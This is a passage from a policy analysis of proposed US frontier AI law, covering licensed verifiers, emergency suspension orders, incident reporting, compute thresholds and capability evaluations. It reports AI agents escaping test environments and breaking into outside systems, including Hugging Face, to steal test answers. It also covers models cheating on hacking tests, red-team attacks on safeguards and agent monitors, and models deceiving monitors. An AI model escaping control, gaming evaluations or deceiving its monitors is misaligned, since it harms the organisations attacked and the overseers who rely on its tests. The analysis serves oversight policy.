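This comparison of costs and benefits could permit a great deal of danger. Suppose a verifier expects a model to bring $60 billion in benefits and puts the chance of a $2 trillion disaster at 1 percent. The expected loss is $20 billion, so the model passes. The bill sets no maximum probability of disaster. It also does not specify whose benefits count, so a developer could argue for including its own profits even though other people would bear the risk.

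The figures would also be very uncertain. A second verifier might put the chance of the same disaster at 4 percent, which would make the expected loss $80 billion and reverse the answer. No test available today could show which verifier was right. The Under Secretary could reduce such disagreements by requiring all verifiers to use similar methods, since each applicant for a licence must submit its methods for approval.

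### How a licensed verifier would work

The design goes back to April 2023, when Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at the University of Toronto, and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed "regulatory markets", in which government sets the objectives and licensed private regulators compete over how to meet them. King sees this approach as the bill's greatest virtue because legislators would not have to write technical tests that soon go out of date, and verifiers could recruit engineers from AI companies and experts from the insurance industry.

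At least every six months, a verifier would send a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so that the developer could not suppress an unfavorable draft. If the report arrived on 1 March, the developer would have until 15 March to describe how it was responding to any recommendations. The verifier would then have a week to give its opinion on whether the response was adequate. By 31 March, the developer would have to send that opinion to the Under Secretary and publish a redacted copy of the original report.

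If a verifier found between reports that its earlier conclusion no longer held, it would have seven days to notify both parties. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the case to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

The bill is much less clear about what follows an unfavourable opinion. It requires the developer to describe its response but does not expressly require it to carry out the recommendations, or to withhold the model until it has. The Under Secretary's rules must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", but that phrase could refer to mistakes by verifiers rather than to unsafe developers. As written, the bill could allow a company to keep selling a model after receiving and publishing a verdict of "inadequate".

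The verifier has an incentive to be strict, because the Under Secretary must revoke its licence if models it has approved turn out not to meet the standard, unless it had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. It also has an incentive to be lenient, because the developer chooses and pays it. King argues that no developer would want a verifier with a reputation for slow or incompetent work, but a developer might be happy with one that was fast, competent and lenient.

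The courts would not add much pressure either. The bill protects verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. A victim would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, and a verifier that had followed the rules would be protected. Without some protection, few firms might accept the work, since a single disaster could bankrupt them. But under the bill, a verifier that was merely careless would risk only its licence.

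Some critics would start with government checks instead. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that government should carry out these checks first, because no independent private market for them exists yet, and hand them over gradually as one develops. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a related point about another plan that relies on private assessors, arguing that government assessment could be faster and more independent because there are only about five frontier laboratories.

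The small number of clients also weakens the threat to revoke a verifier's licence. If two firms verified all five laboratories, revoking one firm's licence might leave several laboratories without a verifier. Government testers would not have that problem, though they would depend on budgets and on an administration that wanted them to succeed.

Another gap in the bill could keep the whole design from taking effect. Very large developers would not have to hire a verifier until a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one that has room for a client. The bill sets a deadline for the licensing rules but not for the first licence, so the duty would never begin if the Under Secretary never granted one.

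### The power to suspend a model

The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order could be narrow, for example letting a company keep selling a model but forbidding tests that give the model internet access.

In an emergency, the Secretary would begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgement. The developer would first get a warning and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide the case within another 30. The Secretary would also have to show the company the information behind the order and prove that the evidence supported it. A provisional order would expire after 45 days at most. A final order would need written findings and last 90 days, and the Secretary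 could renew it only with a new finding based on the facts at that time.

These limits would address much of the criticism of Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic, which gave no evidence, criteria or end date. If he had used this procedure on 12 June, Anthropic could have requested a hearing by 22 June, and the order would have lapsed by 27 July unless he had replaced it with a final one. The actual restrictions ended sooner, on 30 June, but under the bill the company would have received a statement of the reasons for the order and of what it had to do to get its models back.

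Courts could not review a provisional order until a final order replaced it, except on constitutional grounds, so a mistaken order could keep a product off the market for more than six weeks. The Secretary would have to send provisional orders to Congress within three days but would not have to publish them.

The penalty would be up to $10 million per violation, and each day would count as a new violation. Anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years. The order would also cover modified copies of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not escape it by renaming the model.

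The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as any foreseeable and material risk of harm on the scale the bill sets out. A risk can be present today even if the disaster itself is years away. Read literally, the definition would therefore let the Secretary use an emergency power against a danger that was not urgent. A court might insist on the ordinary meaning of "imminent", but drafters could remove the doubt by requiring that the harm itself be likely to happen soon.

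The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. It might not stop another letter like Lutnick's, which relied on export law and the danger that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models. A future Secretary could give the same reason and argue that the case had nothing to do with catastrophic risk. To prevent this, Congress would have to limit the export powers themselves.

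### Would developers have to report the 2026 escapes?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that AI agents had left a test environment or entered systems belonging to others. These events influenced the bill's supporters. In a statement published by Representative Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Erin Houchin, a cosponsor, referred to a model that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week.

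The bill's list of reportable incidents resembles California's, but it drops the requirement of death or injury for the theft of model weights and for a loss of control. This makes a large difference, assuming the models involved were above the compute threshold.

| Disclosure | FRONTIER Act | SB 53 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: agents escape an isolated test and attack Hugging Face | Very likely, as a loss of control, within 72 hours | No, according to the state's emergency office, though the clause on deception leaves some doubt | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach, within five days |
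| Anthropic: models enter outside organisations' systems during tests | Probably, unless the company could show it had kept control | Probably not, for the same reason | Probably, on the same basis |
| Meta: a similar escape | Probably | Probably not | No, because Meta did not sign; the AI Act's own reporting duty may apply |

The European answers also depend on whether the AI Act covers internal testing, which is unsettled. That question does not arise under the federal bill, because its reporting duty does not depend on release and each report must specify whether the incident involved internal use.

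The bill's weak point is that it never defines "loss of control". Suppose a company gives an agent internet access for a test, and the agent enters an outside server without authorisation. Staff are watching and could switch it off at any time. The company might argue that the agent misbehaved but never escaped its control. A drafter could remove the doubt by making any unauthorised entry into an outside system reportable. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, another cosponsor, wanted to add language on containing models and to bring the bill before a committee in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

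The 72 hours begin when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If a monitor raises an alarm on Monday but nobody understands it until Friday, the deadline could fall on the following Monday. A company with poor monitoring would have longer to report an incident than one that noticed it at once.

The public might learn nothing new from the reports, which would be confidential. The Under Secretary would publish no details but would send Congress an annual summary, with company names removed, starting in 2028. State attorneys general could ask to receive the reports. Officials would have no general power to demand documents after an incident, but they could order a very large developer to undergo an extra assessment. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta would presumably all count as very large developers.

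The Commerce Secretary could also have considered an emergency order in July. The attack on Hugging Face came nowhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, but the power to issue an order depends on the risk, not on harm already done. Agents that can break into one company unaided might do far more damage to another, though the Secretary would have had to explain, with evidence, why these agents could.

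### Rival designs

Senator Mark Warner's bill would give the government 45 days of access to models, compared with a maximum of 30 days under Trump's June order. Opponents blocked the bill on 29 September, the day six companies signed the White House accord.

The AI Kill Switch Act, sponsored by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, appeared on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. It would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow down, suspend or shut off their most advanced systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order developers to use that ability after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026).

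The other House bill would fill a gap in the FRONTIER Act. An order to suspend a model works only if the developer can find and stop every copy it runs, and the FRONTIER Act does not require developers to prepare to do this. But Congress could not simply pass both bills, because the FRONTIER Act bars any other law from authorising such restrictions unless that law expressly refers to the Act's emergency section. The sponsors would therefore have to agree on which department was in charge.

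A third design would have CAISI evaluate every frontier model before release. In the version that the Institute for Security and Technology examined, CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute warns that such a requirement is only as effective as CAISI's staff and tools allow. If CAISI had too few testers, it would miss deadlines, and developers would release their models untested without breaking any rule.

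Here is how the FRONTIER Act's answers to four basic questions compare with the alternatives:

| Question | FRONTIER Act | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard? | The Under Secretary sets minimum rules; licensed verifiers judge adequacy | Federal standards that government revises in cycles, with verifiers contributing evidence (ARI) |
| Who tests? | The developer, then a private verifier of its choice | CAISI, before release; government, with 45 days of access (Warner); government examiners and auditors whom government assigns (ARI) |
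| Who can stop a model? | The Commerce Secretary, for 45 days and then 90 at a time | Homeland Security (AI Kill Switch Act); nobody, under the CAISI plan |
| What happens to state law? | States lose three subjects, permanently | States lose laws on model development for three years (June draft) |

Whether developers choose their verifiers or government assigns them may matter most. The plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation would let developers choose accredited verifiers, but government would also assign audits to verifiers, so a developer could not avoid a strict one. The plan would also require developers to tell government confidentially each quarter how far they had automated their own AI research. These reports would give officials some warning if AI began to improve faster than their standards.

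Companies have also made proposals. Anthropic's, from October, uses almost the same definition of catastrophe as the FRONTIER Act, with thresholds of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, as Kyrylenko (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties*. Google and OpenAI have also issued blueprints. According to CSIS, OpenAI was openly advocating government licences for powerful models in 2023. Microsoft's call for compulsory government tests goes further than the FRONTIER Act.

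### The dispute over state law

Republicans in Congress have tried several times to stop states from regulating AI. In June 2025 they added a ten-year ban on state AI laws to a large budget bill, but the Senate took it out. They also tried and failed to put similar language into the annual defence bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that aimed to block state regulation, partly by having the Justice Department challenge state laws in court. The campaign group 5 Calls, in *Protect State-Level AI Regulation* (2025), objects that the executive branch has no authority to do this. It is right on the central point, because a president cannot cancel a state's law by order. He needs an act of Congress, or a court ruling that the state law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution.

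The FRONTIER Act would restrict states much less than those attempts would have. States could no longer impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. They could still regulate how people use AI, protect children, set rules for their own purchases, and apply general laws that do not single out AI developers. California's nuisance suit against OpenAI relies on such general laws, so the bill should not affect it.

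Supporters point out that a developer trains a model once and sells it everywhere. A contributor to Lawfare argues that developing AI is a national matter, while using it is often a local one, such as when a school district decides when teachers may use it. King adds that many state laws could create duplicate paperwork or, worse, contradictory requirements. For example, a company could not obey both laws if one state required that an auditor see certain records and another forbade it.

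In return, the bill would let state attorneys general enforce the federal rules through penalties of up to $1 million for each day a violation continues and injunctions to make developers comply. On paper, California's attorney general would have stronger enforcement powers than SB 53 provides.

Opponents reply that California, New York and Illinois have passed laws while Congress has not, and that the proposed federal audit requirement follows one Illinois had already adopted. If Congress stops states from acting, the next such experiment may never happen. The duplication is also modest so far, because the three state laws are very similar and SB 53 already allows for equivalent federal rules on incidents.

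They can also point to several problems in the text. The ban on state obligations would take effect as soon as the bill became law, but large developers would have another year to publish their federal frameworks. If the president signed the bill on 1 March 2027, California might lose the power to enforce its framework rules that day, and no federal rule would replace them until 1 March 2028. The bill also does not make the ban depend on the federal duties. If a court struck down the federal disclosure duties, perhaps as a violation of free speech, the ban on state disclosure laws could survive.

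The word "new" causes another difficulty. The sponsors' summary lists the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets, but a court might read "new" obligations as only those a state imposes after the federal law takes effect. California's SB 53 would then survive, and companies would face the duplication the clause was meant to end.

The bill would block state rules only on disclosure, audits and incident reports, so it would not give companies the single national rule for AI development that some want. It would probably block California's December proposal to place independent auditors inside AI companies. But its text could allow Senator Becker's plan to limit the computing power devoted to AI research, which falls outside those three areas. It could also allow a duty not to release an unreasonably dangerous model, like the one in SB 1047.

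There is a good case for a single federal reporting system, provided it is working before the state systems stop. Congress could delay the ban on state laws until the federal duties were in force, end the ban automatically if a court struck down those duties, and let it expire after a few years unless Congress renewed it. The June draft had an end date, though it blocked far more state law. ARI also favours narrow, conditional preemption.

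### Where the bills stand in December 2026

LegiScan's record of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee on 23 July, with no further action by early September. The science committee had already approved a narrower bill, Obernolte's proposal to establish CAISI by statute, on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A statute would make the testing body harder for a president to abolish.

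*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by 17 September. The day before, Trahan and Representative Don Beyer led a bipartisan group that urged House leaders to act immediately.

| Proposal | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced in July and referred to two House committees; Trahan offered revisions in November |
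| Great American AI Act | A discussion draft; its frontier rules became the basis of the FRONTIER Act |
| Obernolte's bill on CAISI | Approved by one House committee in June |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in July |
| Warner's bill on 45-day access | Blocked on 29 September |
| Senator Maria Cantwell's framework | A framework for legislation |
| SAFE AI Act | An outline |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google blueprints | Company proposals with no legal force |

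The SAFE AI Act is the newest of these. Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published its outline on 19 November, in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). They have very little time to turn it into a bill that this Congress could pass, because the session ends on 3 January 2027 and all unfinished bills expire then. If the FRONTIER Act has not become law by that date, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it and start again in committee.

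## Training compute as a legal threshold

Laws on frontier models have to define which models they cover, and most do so by the number of operations used in training. The American threshold of 10^26 began as a stopgap in an executive order that President Trump has since revoked. It is simple to apply, but it is only a rough indicator of how dangerous a model is, and it is probably becoming less reliable.

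### Where 10^26 and 10^25 came from

President Biden's order of October 2023 told the Commerce Secretary to define which models its reporting duty covered and to update the definition regularly. Until the Secretary issued a definition, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (Federal Register, 2023). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23.

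California's legislators used the figure in SB 1047 the following year. It reappeared in SB 53, New York's amended RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes another federal bill with the same threshold, under which the Department of Energy would test advanced systems. SB 53 has no separate, lower threshold for biological models. It covers only models designed for general use, so it doesn't apply to a specialised biological model, however much computation its developer used.

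The EU's negotiators were writing their rules at about the same time and treated Biden's order as a benchmark, according to CSIS, but they chose 10^25 for the strictest duties. In the EU, a developer above 10^25 can contest the presumption of systemic risk with evidence about the model's capabilities, as *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains. SB 53 makes no exception for a model that proves harmless.

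### Estimating a model's compute

A common estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of active parameters (the weights the model uses for each piece of text), and D is the number of training tokens (pieces of text, typically a word or part of one). The 6 comes from the work done for each parameter and token. Calculating the model's output takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weight takes about four more.

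Training a model with 400 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations. The EU's strictest duties would apply to this model, but California's law would not.

| Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Above the EU's 10^25? | Above California's 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
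| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| 50 billion, out of 1 trillion in total | 20 trillion | 6 × 10^24 | No | No |

The first row resembles Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, whose training compute the research nonprofit Epoch AI estimates at 3.8 × 10^25 operations. The formula uses active parameters because some models use only a small part of their weights for each token. As the last row shows, such a model can be as large as the one in the second row but need a twentieth of the computation.

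The formula covers pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act also count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and the developer's software rewards success. A developer could finish pretraining at 8 × 10^25 operations and pass California's threshold months later, after another 3 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. SB 53 applies from the start if the developer intended to pass the threshold. Neither text mentions the computation another model uses to write training data, so a developer might leave it out of the total.

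### Why legislators chose compute

Training compute is a rough guide to capability, since models trained with more of it have tended to score higher on tests. It also has practical advantages. SB 53 instructs California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and look for ones that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

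Training compute has two advantages as a legal threshold. First, a company has to reserve chips and set a budget before a large training run, so it knows roughly how many operations it will use, whereas it can't test for dangerous abilities until there is a model to test. Second, two engineers with the same records should arrive at similar totals, even if they disagree about how dangerous the model is.

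Verifying how much compute a developer used is harder. Biden's order addressed this by also requiring owners of computing clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second to report the clusters' location and power. At that speed, a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days, or in a month if it ran at 40 percent of its theoretical maximum. Officials could have compared those reports with what developers declared. SB 53 puts duties only on developers, so California has to start with the company's own count.

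### How many models pass each threshold

Using Epoch AI's data, CSIS counted three models above 10^26 in May 2026 (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. An older Epoch AI list, which stops in mid-2025, has 33 models above 10^25, plus 22 that Epoch AI could not rule out. The totals do not match, and the older one includes eight models for which Epoch AI gives no compute figure.

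These counts are uncertain because many developers do not publish the number of parameters or tokens. Epoch AI often has to estimate the compute for such models from their test scores. When it tried this on models whose compute it knew, its estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. The older list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, below California's threshold. With an error of up to that size in either direction, the true figure could be anywhere from 2.9 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26, so it is unsurprising that CSIS puts the same model above the threshold.

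All three models in CSIS's top group came out by July 2025. Seven models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro, set new records on Epoch AI's index of overall capability between August 2025 and April 2026, but none of them is in that group. They may have used fewer than 10^26 operations, in which case the American threshold misses some of the most capable models. Or they may have used more, but their developers have not published enough for outsiders to verify which developers the law covers.

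There is some evidence for each explanation. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that each main GPT model was about a hundred times larger than the last until GPT-5, which would have needed about 10^27 operations of pretraining to continue the pattern. But Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. CSIS's top group includes none of Anthropic's models, yet the company keeps a framework for its statutory duties, which suggests that it expects the state laws to apply to it.

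Forecasts of how many models will exceed the thresholds vary just as widely. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 (10 to 80 across its scenarios) and more than 200 by 2030. GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 103 to 306 models above the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. The chairs of the code of practice had expected its safety duties to apply to only a few companies.

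### What the threshold misses

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, which is otherwise favorable to SB 53, warns that efficiency has often doubled every 16 months. At that rate, matching what 10^26 operations achieved at the time of Biden's 2023 order would take only about 2 × 10^25 by December 2026. The newer model would fall below SB 53's threshold despite being as capable as an older model the law covers.

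Distillation is another way around the threshold. A developer trains a small model on a large model's answers, and the small model gains some of the large one's abilities at a fraction of the cost. New York's original RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in computing, probably because of alarm over DeepSeek's cheap R1 model. Legislators later removed the clause. CSIS doubts that naming one technique would have been enough, because developers might find other ways to make small, powerful models.

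Compute used for reinforcement learning counts towards the total, but the total does not show what the model was trained to do. A developer could add 2 percent to a model's training compute by training it to break into networks, and that might change the danger far more than doubling the amount of ordinary text in its training data.

No threshold in these laws counts the computation a model uses after training. Suppose a model has a 5 percent chance of breaking into a particular system on each independent attempt. Someone who pays for 100 attempts has a 99 percent chance of at least one success, but the model's training compute is the same as for one attempt.

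California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

### Other ways to decide who is covered

Legislators have combined compute with other tests or proposed alternatives to it.

| Trigger | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
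| Revenue | SB 53: $500 million a year | Companies already measure it | Misses a well-funded developer with few sales |
| Cost of the training run | SB 1047: $100 million | Spares developers with small budgets | Covers fewer models as computing gets cheaper |
| Research spending | FRONTIER Act's upper tiers | Includes the experiments behind a cheap final run | Describes the company, not the model |
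| Official designation | EU, for models below 10^25 | Can reach a small but dangerous model | Developers cannot be sure in advance |
| Capability score | King's proposal for the FRONTIER Act | Closest to the danger itself | Known only after training, and uncertain |

Revenue and research spending help determine who can afford an audit, but they are poor measures of what a model can do. Research spending does at least include the development work behind a model. DeepSeek reportedly spent only $6 million on R1, but CSIS notes that the total cost of the work leading to it appears to have been much higher. To account for this, a Michigan bill combines a low limit of $5 million for one model with a limit of $100 million for all the developer's models over the previous year. Spending also needs to be defined carefully. The definition in the U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act includes money spent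 on security and evaluation, so a company just below a limit could cross it by spending more on safety.

Designation addresses Newsom's objection that a small model can be dangerous. Under a weaker form that California considered for SB 53, the attorney general would have reported such dangers to the legislature, which would have had to pass a new statute to extend the law to more developers. CSIS calls this slower but more democratic than the EU's method. Designation depends on officials knowing about a small model, but its developer has no duty to report it, so they may learn of it only after its release.

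A capability score would measure something closer to what legislators care about, if the tests are valid. Even then, a fixed limit would produce disputes over models that score near it. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.4 Pro a score of 158.6 on its index and GPT-5.5 Pro 161.7. A legal limit of 160 would separate them, but the uncertainty ranges for both scores include 160.

These weaknesses suggest using compute to decide which developers must test their models, and the test results to decide which models need stricter controls. A company above the threshold with a harmless model would pay for some tests and little else. Officials would still need the power to designate dangerous models below the threshold.

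### Who can move the threshold, and in which direction

A fixed compute threshold can become too low or too high, depending on its purpose. If the aim is to regulate only the leading developers, the threshold has to rise as everyone's training runs grow. Larger training runs are no reason to raise a threshold meant to cover every model that could help cause a catastrophe, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is just as dangerous when larger models exist. That threshold may have to fall as training becomes more efficient.

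The European Union's *AI Act* lets the Commission amend the threshold and add benchmarks without a new statute. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, and that Yoshua Bengio and other experts supported both revising it and letting developers rebut the presumption. The Commission made a review one of its priorities for 2026. But Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that it had still not committed to a change, although tens of models were likely to pass the 10^25 threshold within months.

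California's Department of Technology can recommend raising or lowering the threshold, but only the legislature can change it. The department invited public comments until 1 June 2026, and its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the threshold but not lower it. The official would have to review at least every two years whether an increase was warranted. The bill also instructs the official to choose the level that best separates models that present catastrophic risk from those that do not, taking into account advances in algorithmic efficiency. Those advances are usually a reason to lower the threshold, which the official could not do.

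If government testers found in 2029 that a new training method produced a dangerous model with 4 × 10^25 operations, the bill would not require its developer to publish a report on the model or disclose a serious incident. The Under Secretary could only ask Congress for an amendment. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* also points out that the Under Secretary can raise the threshold but not lower it. King, who supports the bill, argues against assuming that progress will always come from bigger training runs. He wants the Under Secretary to be able to move the threshold both ways and, better still, to cover any model that scores high enough on rigorous benchmarks.

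A reasonable argument for the restriction is that Congress may not want one official, appointed without a Senate vote, to extend federal duties to hundreds of smaller developers. If Epoch AI's projection for 2030 is roughly right, an official will also need the power to raise the threshold. But Congress could guard against overreach by setting a minimum threshold of, say, 10^25 and requiring published evidence for any reduction. The bill already delays any change for at least 180 days after the final rule appears, which would give newly covered companies some time to prepare.

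## Capability evaluations as legal tests

A regulator can decide which developers should test their models by counting the operations used in training. What the regulator does next has to depend on the test results, and a court will hold a test to a higher standard than a company's safety team does. A wrong result could keep a harmless product off the market for months or lead the regulator to approve a dangerous one.

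### What a test needs before a penalty can depend on it

The legal limit for alcohol in a driver's blood is a useful comparison. The machine measures the substance that impairs driving, and a second machine gives nearly the same reading. Legislators based the limit on evidence about crashes, and a driver cannot talk the reading down. A capability evaluation that triggered a fine or a ban would need equivalent properties:

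- it measures the danger it names;
- it gives the same result on repetition and in another laboratory;
- its cut-off corresponds to a level of harm;
- neither the developer nor the model can easily game it.

No existing evaluation of frontier models has all four. A rough test is still good enough for a law that only requires developers to run it and publish the score, but not for one that bans a model for scoring 51 instead of 49.

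### Question sets

The cheapest evaluations are exams. Evaluators write questions that require dangerous knowledge, or knowledge closely related to it, and keep the answers private. They put each question to the model several times and calculate the share it gets right. They usually give the same exam to human specialists, because a score is hard to interpret without a comparison.

*Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) presents 322 questions about practical problems in a virology laboratory. Expert virologists, who could search the web, averaged 22 percent on questions chosen to match their specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored 44 percent.

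A question-and-answer test is fairly consistent, because anyone with the questions and the same version of the model can repeat it. It is a weaker measure of danger, because a person who receives a correct answer may still be unable to carry it out. There is also no obvious place to set the cut-off. Expert performance is one option, but passing such tests does not show that the risk is high, as Anthropic concluded about its own models. China's refusal test has a pass mark of 95 percent, but nobody has shown that a model scoring 94 percent does more harm than one scoring 96 percent.

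Exams are also easy to game. A model may have seen the questions during training, whether or not its developer intended this. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 transparency index in which no major developer adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. A government body could keep a large secret bank of questions and draw a new sample for each model. But if it penalised a developer based on the result, the developer would be entitled to see the questions used, and officials would have to replace them.

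### Simulated cyberattacks

To test hacking ability, evaluators build a small network of virtual machines and plant known weaknesses in it. They give the model ordinary hacking tools and a goal, such as taking a particular file. They limit how much text the model may generate, have it attempt the attack several times and count the steps it completes.

In April 2026, AISI reported results for Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a 32-step attack against a simulated corporate network. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

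Breaking into a practice network is much closer to a real attack than answering questions about hacking. But AISI cautioned that its network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. The result therefore does not show that Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended company.

Ten attempts are also too few to enforce a limit. If a model succeeds three times in ten, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7 to 65 percent. If a statute banned models that succeed more than half the time, neither the government nor the developer could prove its case on this evidence. More attempts would narrow the range but would take more computing and staff time.

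Models sometimes cheat on these tests. CAISI reported in late 2025 that some had looked up published solutions to hacking exercises. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were trying to steal the answers to a capability test. A score obtained by copying does not measure the skill being tested, but breaking into another company to get the answers is better evidence of danger than most scores.

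### Trials with people

The fear about biological weapons is that a model could help people do what they could not do alone. Evaluators can measure this help, known as uplift, with a randomized controlled trial, the method researchers use to test new drugs. They recruit people without relevant training and assign them at random to two groups. Both groups get the same task and can use the internet, but only one can use the model. Graders who do not know which group each person was in then compare the results.

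The nonprofit Active Site ran such a trial with 153 novices from June to August 2025, using harmless laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. Four people in the group with AI models (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five (6.6 percent) in the group with only the internet. People with the models did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, and a later analysis that pooled these tasks estimated that the models raised the chance of success by a factor of 1.4. The 95 percent range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have reduced a novice's chances or more than doubled them.

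A law that set its limit at a doubling could not classify those models. A trial would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an increase from 5 to 10 percent. Recruiting that many people and supervising them in a laboratory for weeks would be slow, and the developer would probably have released a newer model before the results arrived.

Shorter trials can give a very different impression. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, describes one in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Plans by people who used the model scored about 2.5 times as high as plans by people who had only the internet. Anthropic released the model with extra safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies did the same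 in 2025. The two trials do not contradict each other, because they used different models and tasks, but a good plan is easier to produce than a working experiment. A statute would have to specify whether "uplift" means help with writing a plan or help with carrying out an experiment.

Trials also become harder to run as people get used to AI. METR found in early 2025 that experienced software developers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI tools. When METR (2026) repeated the study, it cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which it believes changed who took part. It also could not reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once. METR thought the tools had probably begun to speed people up, but considered its data very weak evidence of how much. METR was studying productivity rather than danger, but a biology trial with a similar change in participants would be just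 as hard to defend in court.

### Stress tests of safeguards

A dangerous ability does less harm if users cannot use it, so evaluators also attack the safeguards. They choose requests the model is supposed to refuse, have skilled people try to get answers, and record how long it takes. Specialists then judge whether the answers would help someone cause harm.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) states that the institute found a way round the safeguards of every system it had tested, but that doing so had come to require more effort. Its experts needed about ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. In September 2025, CAISI tested the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models with a common technique for bypassing safeguards. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American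 reference models.

Evaluators have also tested the systems companies use to monitor their own agents. According to METR's list of its publications, a member of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring in early 2026. Later that year, another staff member and a researcher from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's. Both exercises found several new vulnerabilities.

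These tests measure the named danger directly, because a successful attack in the test is the same act as a successful attack in the world, but their results depend on who runs them and how. An attack that takes AISI's specialists seven hours might take a better team two hours or an amateur a month, so a legal minimum of, say, 40 hours would have to define the attacker. Vishwarupe and colleagues point to research showing that published success rates often differ because of how evaluators measured them, not how good the attacks were. One laboratory may count any answer that is not a refusal as a success, while another counts only useful answers. Vishwarupe and colleagues also cite an experiment in which models gave dishonest answers that fooled every automatic monitor tested. A developer fined on such a monitor's evidence would be right to object.

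### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose evaluators make 300 independent attempts to get weapons advice from a model, and the safeguards hold every time. Call the true probability of failure on each attempt p. The chance of seeing no failures is then (1 − p)^300. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence, set this equal to 0.05:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0099, or about 1 percent.

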